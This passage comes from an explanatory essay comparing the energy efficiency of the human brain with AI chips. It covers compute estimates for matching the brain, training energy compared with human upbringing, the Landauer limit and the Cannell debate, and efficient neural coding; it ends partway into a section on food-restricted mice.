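Most of the 170 AI accelerators he surveyed fell below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or passed it. He expected chips to close the remaining gap within about a decade. Based on its specifications, NVIDIA's Rubin is already within the brain's range. It performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 1,800 watts, which is about 10¹³ MACs per joule, counting two operations per MAC.

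Such ratings assume that a chip is doing arithmetic at full speed with the data already in place. When the B300 generated its tokens for sixteen users, it performed about 10¹⁰ MACs per joule, less than 1/300 of the brain's lower figure. This case is unusually bad because a small model uses so little of a GPU's capacity, but every real workload falls short of a chip's rating.

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, concluded that the brain is still roughly 30 to 3,000 times more energy-efficient than AI chips (1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude). To reflect real workloads, he rated chips at 10¹² floating-point operations per joule, about a tenth of their peak, and he assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply only 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴. Using that smaller count with Sharma's figure for chips reduces the brain's advantage to between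 3.5 and 35 times. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how many operations each of them attributes to the brain, and the rest from whether they rate chips by peak or everyday performance.

Scientists have no agreed way to count the brain's operations. Sharma's lower figure covers only spikes crossing synapses. Dendrites also process signals before a neuron fires, and slower chemical signals change how whole groups of neurons respond. Including these raises the total by orders of magnitude. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* suggests that the brain's efficiency may stay unknown until scientists define a biological equivalent of the floating-point operation, which it calls a BioFlop.

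The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided part of this problem by asking a different question. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, whatever the brain itself does. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what people can do. It gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A range like this results from taking 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second and allowing between 1 and 100 operations for each.
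- The functional method takes a part of the nervous system that machines can already imitate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this less weight, since other parts of the brain may work differently and the imitations are incomplete.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit to set a ceiling. He thought it less than 10% likely that the brain's tasks need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.
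- The communication method works from how much information the brain's parts send one another. He did not check these estimates closely.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, but stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus. The table shows the power a machine would need to reach the low, middle and high figures, first at Sharma's everyday chip efficiency and then at Rubin's 4-bit rating. The brain does the same tasks on 20 watts.

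| Computing that would match the brain | Power at 10¹² FLOP per joule | Power at Rubin's 4-bit rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10 watts | 0.5 watts |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,000 watts | about 50 watts |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100,000 watts | about 5,000 watts |

Chips are already more efficient than brains if the lowest figure is right, but hundreds or thousands of times less efficient if the highest is. Hardware engineers could not easily close a gap that large, and we cannot find out which row is right by measuring chips.

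The table probably makes chips look more efficient than they are, because Carlsmith assumed that a machine would have enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software. But his figures are for amounts of computation that would be enough, and a better algorithm might need less.

A chip can use more energy than a brain per operation and still use less per word, partly because of good algorithms. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's reply takes around 100 trillion calculations. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs between 70 and 700 trillion synaptic operations every second. The reply therefore takes no more operations than about a second and a half of brain activity, while a person would need a minute or more to speak it. Much of the brain's activity in that minute has nothing to do with choosing words, and a language model, which has no body to look after, doesn't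 need to do that work.

### Energy to learn

In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded to concerns about the energy needed to train AI by telling an audience in New Delhi that humans take energy to train too. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he counted 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Industry leaders and environmental campaigners criticised the comparison, but the quantities are easy to calculate.

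Olin-Ammentorp counts the energy used by the whole body, about 100 watts, because children learn by moving around and sensing the world. Over 25 years that comes to 22 megawatt-hours, about what it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights. Leading models take far more energy to train. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch multiplied 246 million hours of H100 use by the chip's 700 watts, roughly doubled the result to include other hardware, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and took off a quarter because the chips don't run at full power throughout. The total is about as much energy as 14,000 people get from food between birth and age 25.

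Food is only a small part of the energy used to raise a person, at least in a rich country. Ostrovsky compares Grok 4's training with a year's energy use by a town of 4,000 Americans, or about 78 megawatt-hours per person, including heating, transport and industry. At that rate, 25 years of upbringing take about 1,900 megawatt-hours, so training Grok 4 used as much energy as about 160 upbringings. Olin-Ammentorp's figure suits a comparison of how efficiently brains and machines learn. The 1,900 megawatt-hour figure is closer to what a society uses to produce an educated adult, though most of that energy would be used whether or not the person learned anything.

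The totals for models also leave out the many experiments companies run before the final training run and the many models they abandon. At the three companies that Ostrovsky lists, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run took less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development. If that holds for xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours. The totals for humans leave out the energy used during evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain a baby starts with. That energy, like the energy used to develop a model, is spread over everyone who benefits.

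The main advantage of machines here is that they can be copied. Producing one educated person takes 22 megawatt-hours of food energy, and the next person needs the same amount again. A company can copy a trained model onto any number of chips using almost no energy. Once Grok 4 does as much work as 14,000 people, its final training run has used less energy than was in the food it took to raise and educate them.

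The training energy per reply depends on how long a model stays in use. If a model answers a trillion messages, 310 gigawatt-hours of training energy adds 0.31 watt-hours to each reply, the same as the median energy that Oviedo and colleagues found for producing one. But answering a trillion messages takes almost three years at a billion a day, and companies usually replace their models sooner. If a model lasted six months at that rate, its training energy would be about 1.7 watt-hours per reply, several times the energy used to produce the reply.

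Even so, training takes many more operations than a human upbringing. Ostrovsky puts the training of recent leading models at around 10²⁶ calculations. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain performs between 5 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ synaptic operations in 25 years, some 200 to 2,000 times fewer. The gap exists partly because models learn from far more text than anyone could read. Standard training also adds operations by adjusting all of a model's weights over and over, whereas the brain changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, and does so while in use.

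Current models also can't easily keep learning after training. A chatbot can use what a user has told it while the text stays in the conversation, but storing that knowledge in its weights takes another round of training. Olin-Ammentorp argues that nobody has yet found an efficient way for a large model to choose which weights to update as it works. A robot that had to learn the layout and habits of one household would do so separately from every other robot, so the energy used for that learning could not be spread across millions of users.

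## How close the brain comes to the physical limits of computation

The best chips are now rated to perform about as many multiplications per joule as the brain performs synaptic operations, but this doesn't show how much more efficient either could become. Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation, and researchers have compared the brain's energy use with it. Their estimates range from 1.26 to 100 million times the minimum, mostly because researchers disagree about which minimum applies and which brain activities count as computing.

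### The least energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine must release heat whenever it erases information. His argument uses entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

1. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in two states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
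2. Erasing the bit sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before. One state remains, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Adding entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T times the entropy added. Erasing the bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2.

This minimum is the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, it comes to

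1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel called the principle little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. The notes are from Carlsmith's talks with experts, published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he wrote his report on the brain's computing power. Experiments also support the principle. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) cites one in which researchers held a tiny particle in focused laser light and erased a bit using close to the minimum energy.

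A brain that spent its whole 20 watts on erasing bits at this rate could erase

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

*Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) calculates that this would be enough to rewrite one bit in every synapse 7 to 70 million times a second. An average synapse receives less than one spike a second, so the figure is a very loose ceiling. It is the basis of the limit method in Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith converted erasures into a ceiling on FLOP/s by assuming that it takes no more than about one FLOP to match whatever the brain does per erased bit. Riedel thought that reasonable. The physicist Jared Kaplan agreed, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), but expected the true amount of computation to be many orders of magnitude lower. He compared the method to using the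 world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

Brains have to discard a lot of information. Riedel's example is a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off it towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce the information they carry to a choice between dodging left and dodging right.

### Why working switches use more

Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022) makes the fullest case that the brain is near its limits, and it starts from the difference between erasing a bit and erasing it reliably. A switch keeps its state because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1, and random thermal motion sometimes carries it over. The chance of an error is roughly

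p ≈ e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier. If E equals the Landauer limit, p is exactly one half, and the switch is no better than a coin toss. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (eV, a unit of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) brings the errors down to one or two in a hundred. At 1 eV they fall to around one in 10¹⁷. A modern chip has hundreds of billions of transistors switching around a billion times a second, so it needs something near the higher figure, which is over 50 times the Landauer limit.

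The pseudonymous physics writer DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the barrier's energy doesn't have to turn into heat. A machine could represent a bit with 1 eV, recover most of that energy when it erased the bit, and lose only kT ln 2. Cannell replied that every conventional computer turns all of that energy into heat, and so does the brain. Both points are correct, and much of their later argument repeats this disagreement.

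Faster computation also uses more energy. A machine approaches the Landauer limit only by changing its state very gradually, so reaching the limit would take unlimited time. Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* puts it at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds for a change involving energy kT. A spike takes about a millisecond, tens of billions of times longer, so this limit does not constrain neurons.

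### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, so a machine that erased almost nothing could in principle use far less energy. Ordinary logic constantly discards information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The other three combinations all give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. One such gate takes two bits, a and b, leaves a unchanged, and replaces b with 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Applying it twice restores the original bits.

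A long reversible computation accumulates intermediate results, and erasing them at the end would use the energy the machine had saved. The physicist Charles Bennett found that the machine can avoid this by copying out its answer, then running the computation backwards until its working memory is blank again. According to Riedel, this makes large computations two to three times slower at worst and needs only modestly more memory.

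David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that reusing a reversible computer requires erasing everything it stored along the way, as well as its old input, which cancels the energy savings. Riedel's answer is that inputs and outputs are usually tiny compared with the intermediate results. This seems right for long computations, since Bennett's backward run returns the memory holding the intermediate results to its starting state without erasure.

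The practical obstacles are more serious. An ordinary chip restores every signal to a clean level at each step, which erases noise along with information. A reversible machine can't do this freely, so errors build up and correcting them takes energy. Riedel also noted that conventional computers lose thousands of kT per operation to other causes, so avoiding erasure saves almost nothing until engineers remove those losses. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) also predicts that practical reversible machines will release significant heat.

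Nobody in the dispute thinks the brain computes reversibly. Kaplan pointed out that neurons make their signals large enough to stand out from noise and let transmitter molecules diffuse between cells, both of which produce unrecoverable heat.

### The argument that the brain is near the limit

Cannell concluded that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit on energy efficiency for its size. His argument has four steps.

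1. **Bits.** A usable bit needs 0.1 to 1 eV, depending on how reliable it has to be.
2. **Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on and lose its energy. Sending a bit then takes about 1 eV per nanometre, or roughly 100 femtojoules per millimetre. Low-reliability signals with error correction bring this down to about 10. Real chip wires fall in the same range. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, so at 10 bits a second its wiring needs about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if it tolerates more errors.
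3. **Synapses.** A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its strength, and it does so with a crowd of ions. The number that cross varies randomly by about the square root of the total, so 256 distinguishable levels (8 bits) take around 256², or 65,536 ions. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV each, the brain's synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. **Heat.** Shorter wires would use less energy, but a much smaller brain giving off the same heat would be too hot.

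Wires and synapses together therefore need about 1 watt, and Cannell took the brain's actual power to be 10 watts. He allowed that the gap between the two could be a few orders of magnitude without the restriction on size.

### Wires

Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance for nothing. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explained why real wires use so much more than zero. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so engineers put 500 millivolts on the wires as well. A signal needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise in the wire. The energy for charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so chips use about

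(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times more than the wires themselves require. Removing the excess would take a tiny voltage converter at each transistor, or a new kind of switch. Byrnes thought that several such devices were physically sound, but he did not expect manufacturers to adopt them soon.

He also weakened the best evidence for the tile model, its agreement with real chips. Ordinary circuit theory at 500 millivolts gives about the same energy per millimetre, so we can't tell from the agreement which explanation is right.

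In 2023, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* invited readers to test these claims. One entrant, spxtr, calculated the energy loss in a 100-metre coaxial cable. Of 1 watt of signal put in, 94 milliwatts come out and the other 906 turn into heat. At its maximum rate of 160 billion bits a second, the cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. The contest's organiser had been sympathetic to Cannell, but wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

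The cable shows that the proposed limit isn't a law of physics, but a brain couldn't use such cables because billions of them wouldn't fit inside a skull. Cannell replied to his critics that he had always meant conventional, irreversible machines, and agreed that he should say so each time. DaemonicSigil answered that the claim then depends on how hard it is to build superconducting or optical wires. An engineering limit of that kind, unlike a thermodynamic one, may be overcome by a new invention.

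### Synapses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since around 2000, had estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit requires. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) quotes his reason, which was that neurons pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite to send one spike. During the prize contest he also cited the roughly 10,000 transmitter molecules that carry a spike across a synapse, and asked why a multiplication should need 100,000 times the energy of erasing a bit.

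Cannell answered that a synapse does more than one multiplication. It stores a weight, reads it, applies it to the incoming spike, passes on the result and adjusts the weight based on experience. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do all this. Yudkowsky said this still didn't explain why the synapse needed so many molecules.

DaemonicSigil questioned whether the multiplication has to use a crowd of ions at all. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most the 16 bits that went in. At the Landauer limit that takes 0.32 eV, against the roughly 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributed to Cannell's analog version. Cannell called the comparison nonsense, because it leaves out the reliable bits and the wiring that any real multiplier needs. (In practice, analog circuits use less energy at low precision and digital ones at high precision.)

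Lennie's ion counts show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of minimum energy. When a synapse releases transmitter, the receiving cell uses about 140,000 ATP, or about 70,000 eV, to pump the ions back out. The table divides this energy by several possible minimums.

| Minimum for one synaptic event | Energy | The synapse uses |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.0185 eV | 3.8 million times more |
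| Digital 8-bit multiplication, erasing 16 bits at the limit | 0.32 eV | about 220,000 times more |
| The same, losing 1 eV for each bit | 16 eV | about 4,400 times more |
| Analog multiplication at 4.7 bits | about 100 eV | about 700 times more |
| Analog multiplication at 8 bits | 10,000 eV | 7 times more |
| Cannell's digital circuit, with wiring | 100,000 to 1,000,000 eV | less than the circuit |

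Yudkowsky's and Cannell's figures are both roughly consistent with the same measurement. The row for 4.7 bits uses the average precision that Olin-Ammentorp took from the literature. Cannell's choice of 8 bits matters a lot, because each bit of precision removed cuts the number of ions needed to about a quarter. Cannell acknowledged that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argued that the few precise ones account for most of the energy.

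The physicists whom Carlsmith consulted in 2020 tended to agree with Yudkowsky. Wolpert expected neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, since they use complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, though he said he didn't know. By contrast, he had helped show that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, come within about a factor of 100 of Landauer's bound. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the limit, and mentioned biological signals that use billions of molecules to convey about five bits. These were informal judgements, which Open Philanthropy recorded in summary, and they were not responses to Cannell's argument, which came two years later.

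### Heat

Cannell used the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates, to argue against a smaller brain. He spread 10 watts over 0.01 square metres, or 1,000 watts per square metre, about the strength of strong sunlight. A surface that lost heat only by radiation would settle at about 90 °C. If the brain were a tenth as wide and gave off the same heat, it would reach around 1,180 kelvin, or a little over 900 °C.

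As Cannell noted, the body prevents this by pumping blood and sweating. The law is therefore a poor guide, because brains and chips lose most of their heat by conduction into something cooler, which scales differently. If every dimension of a brain halves, its wires use half the power and its surface shrinks to a quarter, so each square centimetre must shed twice the heat. The heat also has half as far to go, which doubles the flow for the same difference in temperature. In this simple model, a smaller brain gets no hotter. Cannell objected that a coolant can carry away only so much heat per unit of surface. That could limit a brain cooled by warm blood, but engineers can use a colder liquid.

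Cannell's calculation also uses too small a surface area. He gives the brain's volume as 1,000 cubic centimetres, and a sphere of that volume has nearly five times the surface area he uses.

### What counts as the brain's work

The comparison depends on both the chosen minimum and how much computing the brain does, and estimates of the latter vary even more. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. In its model, the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, each erasing 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts. The paper compares this with an estimated 3 watts of actual use. Olin-Ammentorp's highest figure for the brain is 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. Using that figure in the same formula gives a minimum of about 0.3 milliwatts, and the estimated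 3 watts is roughly 11,000 times as much.

Other estimates put the brain further from the limit. Sharma estimates the gap at a factor of about 10⁶, but warns that a floating-point operation involves many bits and so doesn't compare directly with a single erasure. Levy and Calvert found a factor of 10⁸ for the human cortex, using their own definition of neural computation.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, set out what anyone making such a claim should report. The list includes:

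- the boundary of the system, including whether the energy covers cooling, sensing and movement
- the baseline, meaning whether the figure is total energy or only the extra that a task adds
- how finely the measurement separates one state from another, since a continuous quantity could otherwise hold unlimited information
- the time taken, because slower machines can use less energy
- whether the machine reuses its memory, and who pays for blanking it.

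They proved that a machine that starts with a supply of blank memory can record any number of bits while releasing almost no heat, if the energy used to blank the memory isn't counted, which is why the last item matters. Under these rules, Cannell's comparison applies to the total power of a machine that matches the brain's size and speed and erases memory as it runs. The half-million figure does not restrict size, speed or method.

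Takahashi and Hayashi also used a measure closer to intelligence than the number of operations. They compared two language models from the same family, one with 410 million weights and one with a billion. The larger model took about 4.4 billion more joules to train. It predicts text better by about half a bit per token, which adds up to 450 million bits over a billion test tokens. The gain is 0.1 bits per extra joule, while the Landauer limit at room temperature would allow 3.5 × 10²⁰. This result grows with the length of the test, and they acknowledge that it depends on convention. Even so, hardware that uses some ten million times the minimum energy for each operation can be many more orders of magnitude above the minimum for learning.

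The same distinction applies to the brain. One participant in the prize discussion argued that Cannell had confused the computing needed to model a synapse with the computing the synapse does. Simulating the particles in a box of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the gas isn't performing 10¹⁵ operations. Cannell answered that synapses do useful work of a known kind, and that people rate chips by their operations even when a program wastes most of them. This defends a claim about hardware but doesn't show that the brain needs all those operations to think. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) thought it very unlikely that the brain makes the best possible use of computation for general intelligence, and no one has a theory of how much computation general intelligence requires. If half the brain's synaptic operations contributed nothing to its abilities, the brain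 would use twice the energy it needed, even if each operation were perfectly efficient.

### How far machines could pass the brain

Cannell cared how close the brain is to the limits of computation because of the consequences for AI. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, he reasoned, hardware could improve another millionfold after matching it. He thought that would take perhaps two decades at the 2022 pace, and much less if AI sped up the work. If the brain is already close to those limits, machines would match it only near the end of what conventional chips can do, with little further improvement.

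Chips are far above the Landauer limit. NVIDIA's Rubin uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for a 4-bit multiply-accumulate, enough to erase around 35 million bits at that limit at room temperature. How much of that gap engineers can close is uncertain. Cannell thought that 2021 GPUs were within a factor of 10 to 100 of what irreversible circuits could achieve with the same logic, speed and error rate. But a chip that stores weights beside its multipliers avoids much of the wiring energy while staying within Cannell's limits.

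Even if Cannell is right that no practical machine can do the brain's operations with much less energy, machines could still surpass people, because they aren't restricted to 20 watts or the size of a skull. During the prize discussion, Byrnes imagined a machine that matched a human brain and used 1,000 times the power. Its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, well below the minimum wage where he lived. Cannell replied that the world then produced less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million such machines even if they used all of it. Such a limit would restrict the number of machines but not how capable each one could be. It would matter most for battery-powered robots, which, like animals, have to carry their energy with them.

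## Whether scarce energy produces better ways of computing

An animal has to find all the energy its brain uses. Some neuroscientists think that this shortage, besides limiting brains, pushed them towards good methods of computing. The argument has three steps:

1. A brain with a tight energy budget has to represent things economically, with few spikes and small synaptic currents.
2. The most economical way to represent the world is to exploit its regularities, so an economical brain acquires a model of how the world works.
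3. Such a model is a large part of intelligence, so scarce energy helped to make brains intelligent.

Energy affects how neurons represent things. The evidence is weaker that saving energy can lead to a model of the world, and it can do so only if something else requires the system to represent the world accurately. There is little direct evidence that scarcity made any brain or machine more capable.

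### Information per unit of energy

In 1969 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow used the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of a nervous system to represent the same thing with fewer and fewer spikes. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) also considered the energy that neurons use, including when they are silent.

Suppose that each of 100 neurons either fires or stays silent during a short interval, and that each fires with probability p, independently of the others. The number of bits the group can carry is

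H = 100 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)].

This is largest when p is one half, since a neuron that fires half the time is as unpredictable as a tossed coin. But spikes use energy. If each spike adds 1 unit and keeping a neuron at its resting voltage takes r units, the group uses 100 × (p + r) units. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2017), in *Co-emergence of multi-scale cortical activities of irregular firing, oscillations and avalanches*, define efficiency as bits divided by energy. Lennie estimated that a strong signal uses over 100 times as much energy as keeping the resting voltage for the same time, so r is about 0.01.

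| Average number of neurons firing, out of 100 | Bits carried | Energy units | Bits per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 46.9 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 100 | 51 | 2.0 |

Efficiency peaks when about 3 in 100 neurons fire, the same optimum that Lennie took from Levy and Baxter's analysis. When only 1 in 100 fires, half the energy goes to maintaining resting voltages.

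Scarce energy favours a code that carries less information per neuron. The most energy-efficient code carries less than a fifth of what the same neurons could carry with half of them firing. A brain could make up the difference with more cells. About 515 neurons using the efficient code would carry 100 bits for 21 units of energy, compared with 51 units for 100 neurons with half of them firing. But the brain would have to grow the extra cells and fit them inside the skull, which the formula leaves out.

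The best level of activity also depends on r. Yang and colleagues estimate that r is between 0.005 and 0.1, which puts the best level at 1 to 8 spikes a second, or 2% to 16% of neurons active in any 20-millisecond interval. If r were 1, meaning that a silent neuron used as much energy as a spike adds, the best proportion would be 38%. Hardware whose units use nearly as much energy when silent as when active would gain little from keeping them silent.

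Attwell and Laughlin reached a similar conclusion by counting combinations. A brain region that had to signal which of 100 events was happening could give each event its own neuron, but it would then have to maintain 100 neurons. If it used a pair of active neurons for each event, it would need only 15, because 15 neurons form 105 different pairs. They predicted in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* that at most 15% of neurons would be active at once.

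The human cortex appears to be less active than any of these optimums. Lennie estimated that the energy supply allows only 1 neuron in 312 to be strongly active at once, whereas he put the most efficient proportion at 1% to 4%. He calculated that if 3% of the neurons in an active region fire strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex can be active, which must limit how many tasks a person can do at the same time. On these figures, the limited energy supply favours an efficient code but also keeps most of the cortex from using one at any moment.

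*The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* points out that Levy and Baxter's analysis assumes neurons without noise. The analysis also measures only capacity, meaning how many different patterns a group of neurons could produce. Yang and colleagues simulated a network of spiking neurons and found that it had the most capacity per unit of energy when its activity looked most like the cortex's, with irregular firing and moderate synchrony. But by this measure, 100 neurons firing at random carry as many bits as 100 neurons that describe a face.

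### Codes that fit the world

The theory of efficient coding says that neurons should avoid signalling what the receiver could have predicted. Neighbouring points in most scenes have similar brightness, so reporting only the differences from what the surroundings suggest takes less activity than reporting every point separately. A system can do this only if it has some knowledge of what to expect, so the need to limit activity could lead it to develop a model of the world. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* argues that when signals arrive in sequence, prediction follows directly from efficient coding and needs no separate machinery.

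Sparse coding is a version of the same idea. Barlow proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately while keeping as few of them active as possible. Bruno Olshausen and David Field later turned this into a learning procedure, which Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, describe. The model rebuilds each small patch of an image by adding together patterns from a stored set, one pattern per unit. It learns the patterns that minimise

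½ × (squared difference between patch and reconstruction) + λ × (penalty on active units),

where λ sets how much economy matters compared with accuracy. After training on photographs of natural scenes, the patterns resemble short bars at particular positions and angles. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, respond to just such bars. Nobody had programmed edges into the model. Natural scenes contain a lot of them, so a few edges describe a patch well.

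This is the best support for the idea that economical codes capture the structure of the world, but half of the formula measures accuracy, not economy. Without the accuracy term, the best solution is for every unit to stay silent. *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints* argues that limits on energy and wiring make neurons prioritise the features that matter most for behaviour. Such limits give a brain a reason to drop detail, but which details matter depends on what the animal needs to do.

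How activity is limited matters too. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared the usual penalty, on the total strength of activity, with penalties closer to a count of active units. With equally sparse activity, the usual method needed ten times as many units as the best alternative to reconstruct images equally well. Yet both methods produced units similar to those in the visual cortex, so this resemblance did not show which code was better.

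Efficient codes also have a disadvantage for general intelligence, which includes coping with unfamiliar tasks. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* notes that a code efficient for one set of statistics is inefficient for others. Neurons can adapt when their surroundings change, but a brain that has discarded whatever was useless in its past environment may lack what a new problem requires.

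### Networks trained to save energy

Researchers can add an energy penalty to an artificial network and see what it learns. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, did this with sequences of handwritten digits. The digits always appeared in numerical order, starting from a random one and returning to zero after nine. Each network had 784 units, and each unit received the brightness of one pixel, which the network could not learn to ignore. Only the connections between units could change. At each step, a unit's total drive was

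a = p + x,

where x is the input from its pixel and p is the input from the other units. Training minimised the average size of a, which stands in for the energy used by spikes and synapses.

The ten networks learned to predict the next digit and inhibit the units it was about to excite. As a sequence went on, their predictions sharpened and their energy use fell. Ali and colleagues found that about 17 units in each network carried predictions and about 550 responded to unexpected input. When they disabled the prediction units, the networks predicted only a blurry average of all the digits and their energy use stopped falling over the sequence. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect. The main results also held for colour photographs in ten categories.

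Much of this follows from what the network was trained to minimise. Since x is fixed, the network can reduce a only by bringing p close to −x, which means predicting the input and cancelling it. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that there is "little to no difference" here between minimising energy and predicting the input. The separation into prediction units and error units is a more substantial finding, because the training goal did not require it.

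The comparison networks show that saving energy does not always lead to good predictions. Networks trained only to reduce their units' output did so with strong, imprecise inhibition, and used more energy overall because their synapses were so active. Adding a penalty on large connection strengths brought their energy use close to the main networks', but their inhibition stayed broad, so they still predicted what came next less precisely.

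Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, trained a network to minimise the same quantity a while it received a series of glimpses of natural scenes and signals about the eye movements between them. The network learned to predict the next glimpse, and to do so it converted positions relative to the eye into positions relative to the image. This is closer to a useful skill than anticipating digits, because animals have to keep track of a stable scene while their eyes move. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, extended the approach to networks whose units communicate by spikes.

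A brain also uses energy to grow and maintain its connections. In *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) gave each unit of a network a position in three-dimensional space and penalized long connections while training the networks on simple inference problems. The networks formed clusters of units with similar functions, linked so that a signal could get from any unit to any other in a few steps. Single units also responded to combinations of features. Primate cortex has all of these properties, and they appeared together in these networks. Achterberg told the University of Cambridge that the work could "help us understand why brains look like they do". The researchers did not claim that the networks performed better on the task.

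*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* comes closer to testing ability. It reports that networks given the brain's real geometry had a learning advantage, but the comparison was with another brain-like arrangement, which confined the task's inputs and outputs to particular brain systems. The networks also took on the brain's geometry early in training and partly lost it as they learned the task, which suggests that matching the geometry and learning the task were competing goals.

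Real brains seem to face the same competition. Karbowski (2003), in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?*, calculated that two randomly chosen cortical neurons are about 170 times less likely to be connected in a human than in a rat. Connectivity between whole cortical areas falls much less, if at all, as brains get larger. He suggested that limited biochemical resources reduce the brain's computing power.

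### What underfed mice lose

Experiments on animals can show how a real brain, rather than a computer model with an energy penalty, responds to having less energy. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks until they had lost 15% of their weight. The mice ate until they were full before each recording, so that short-term hunger would not affect the results.

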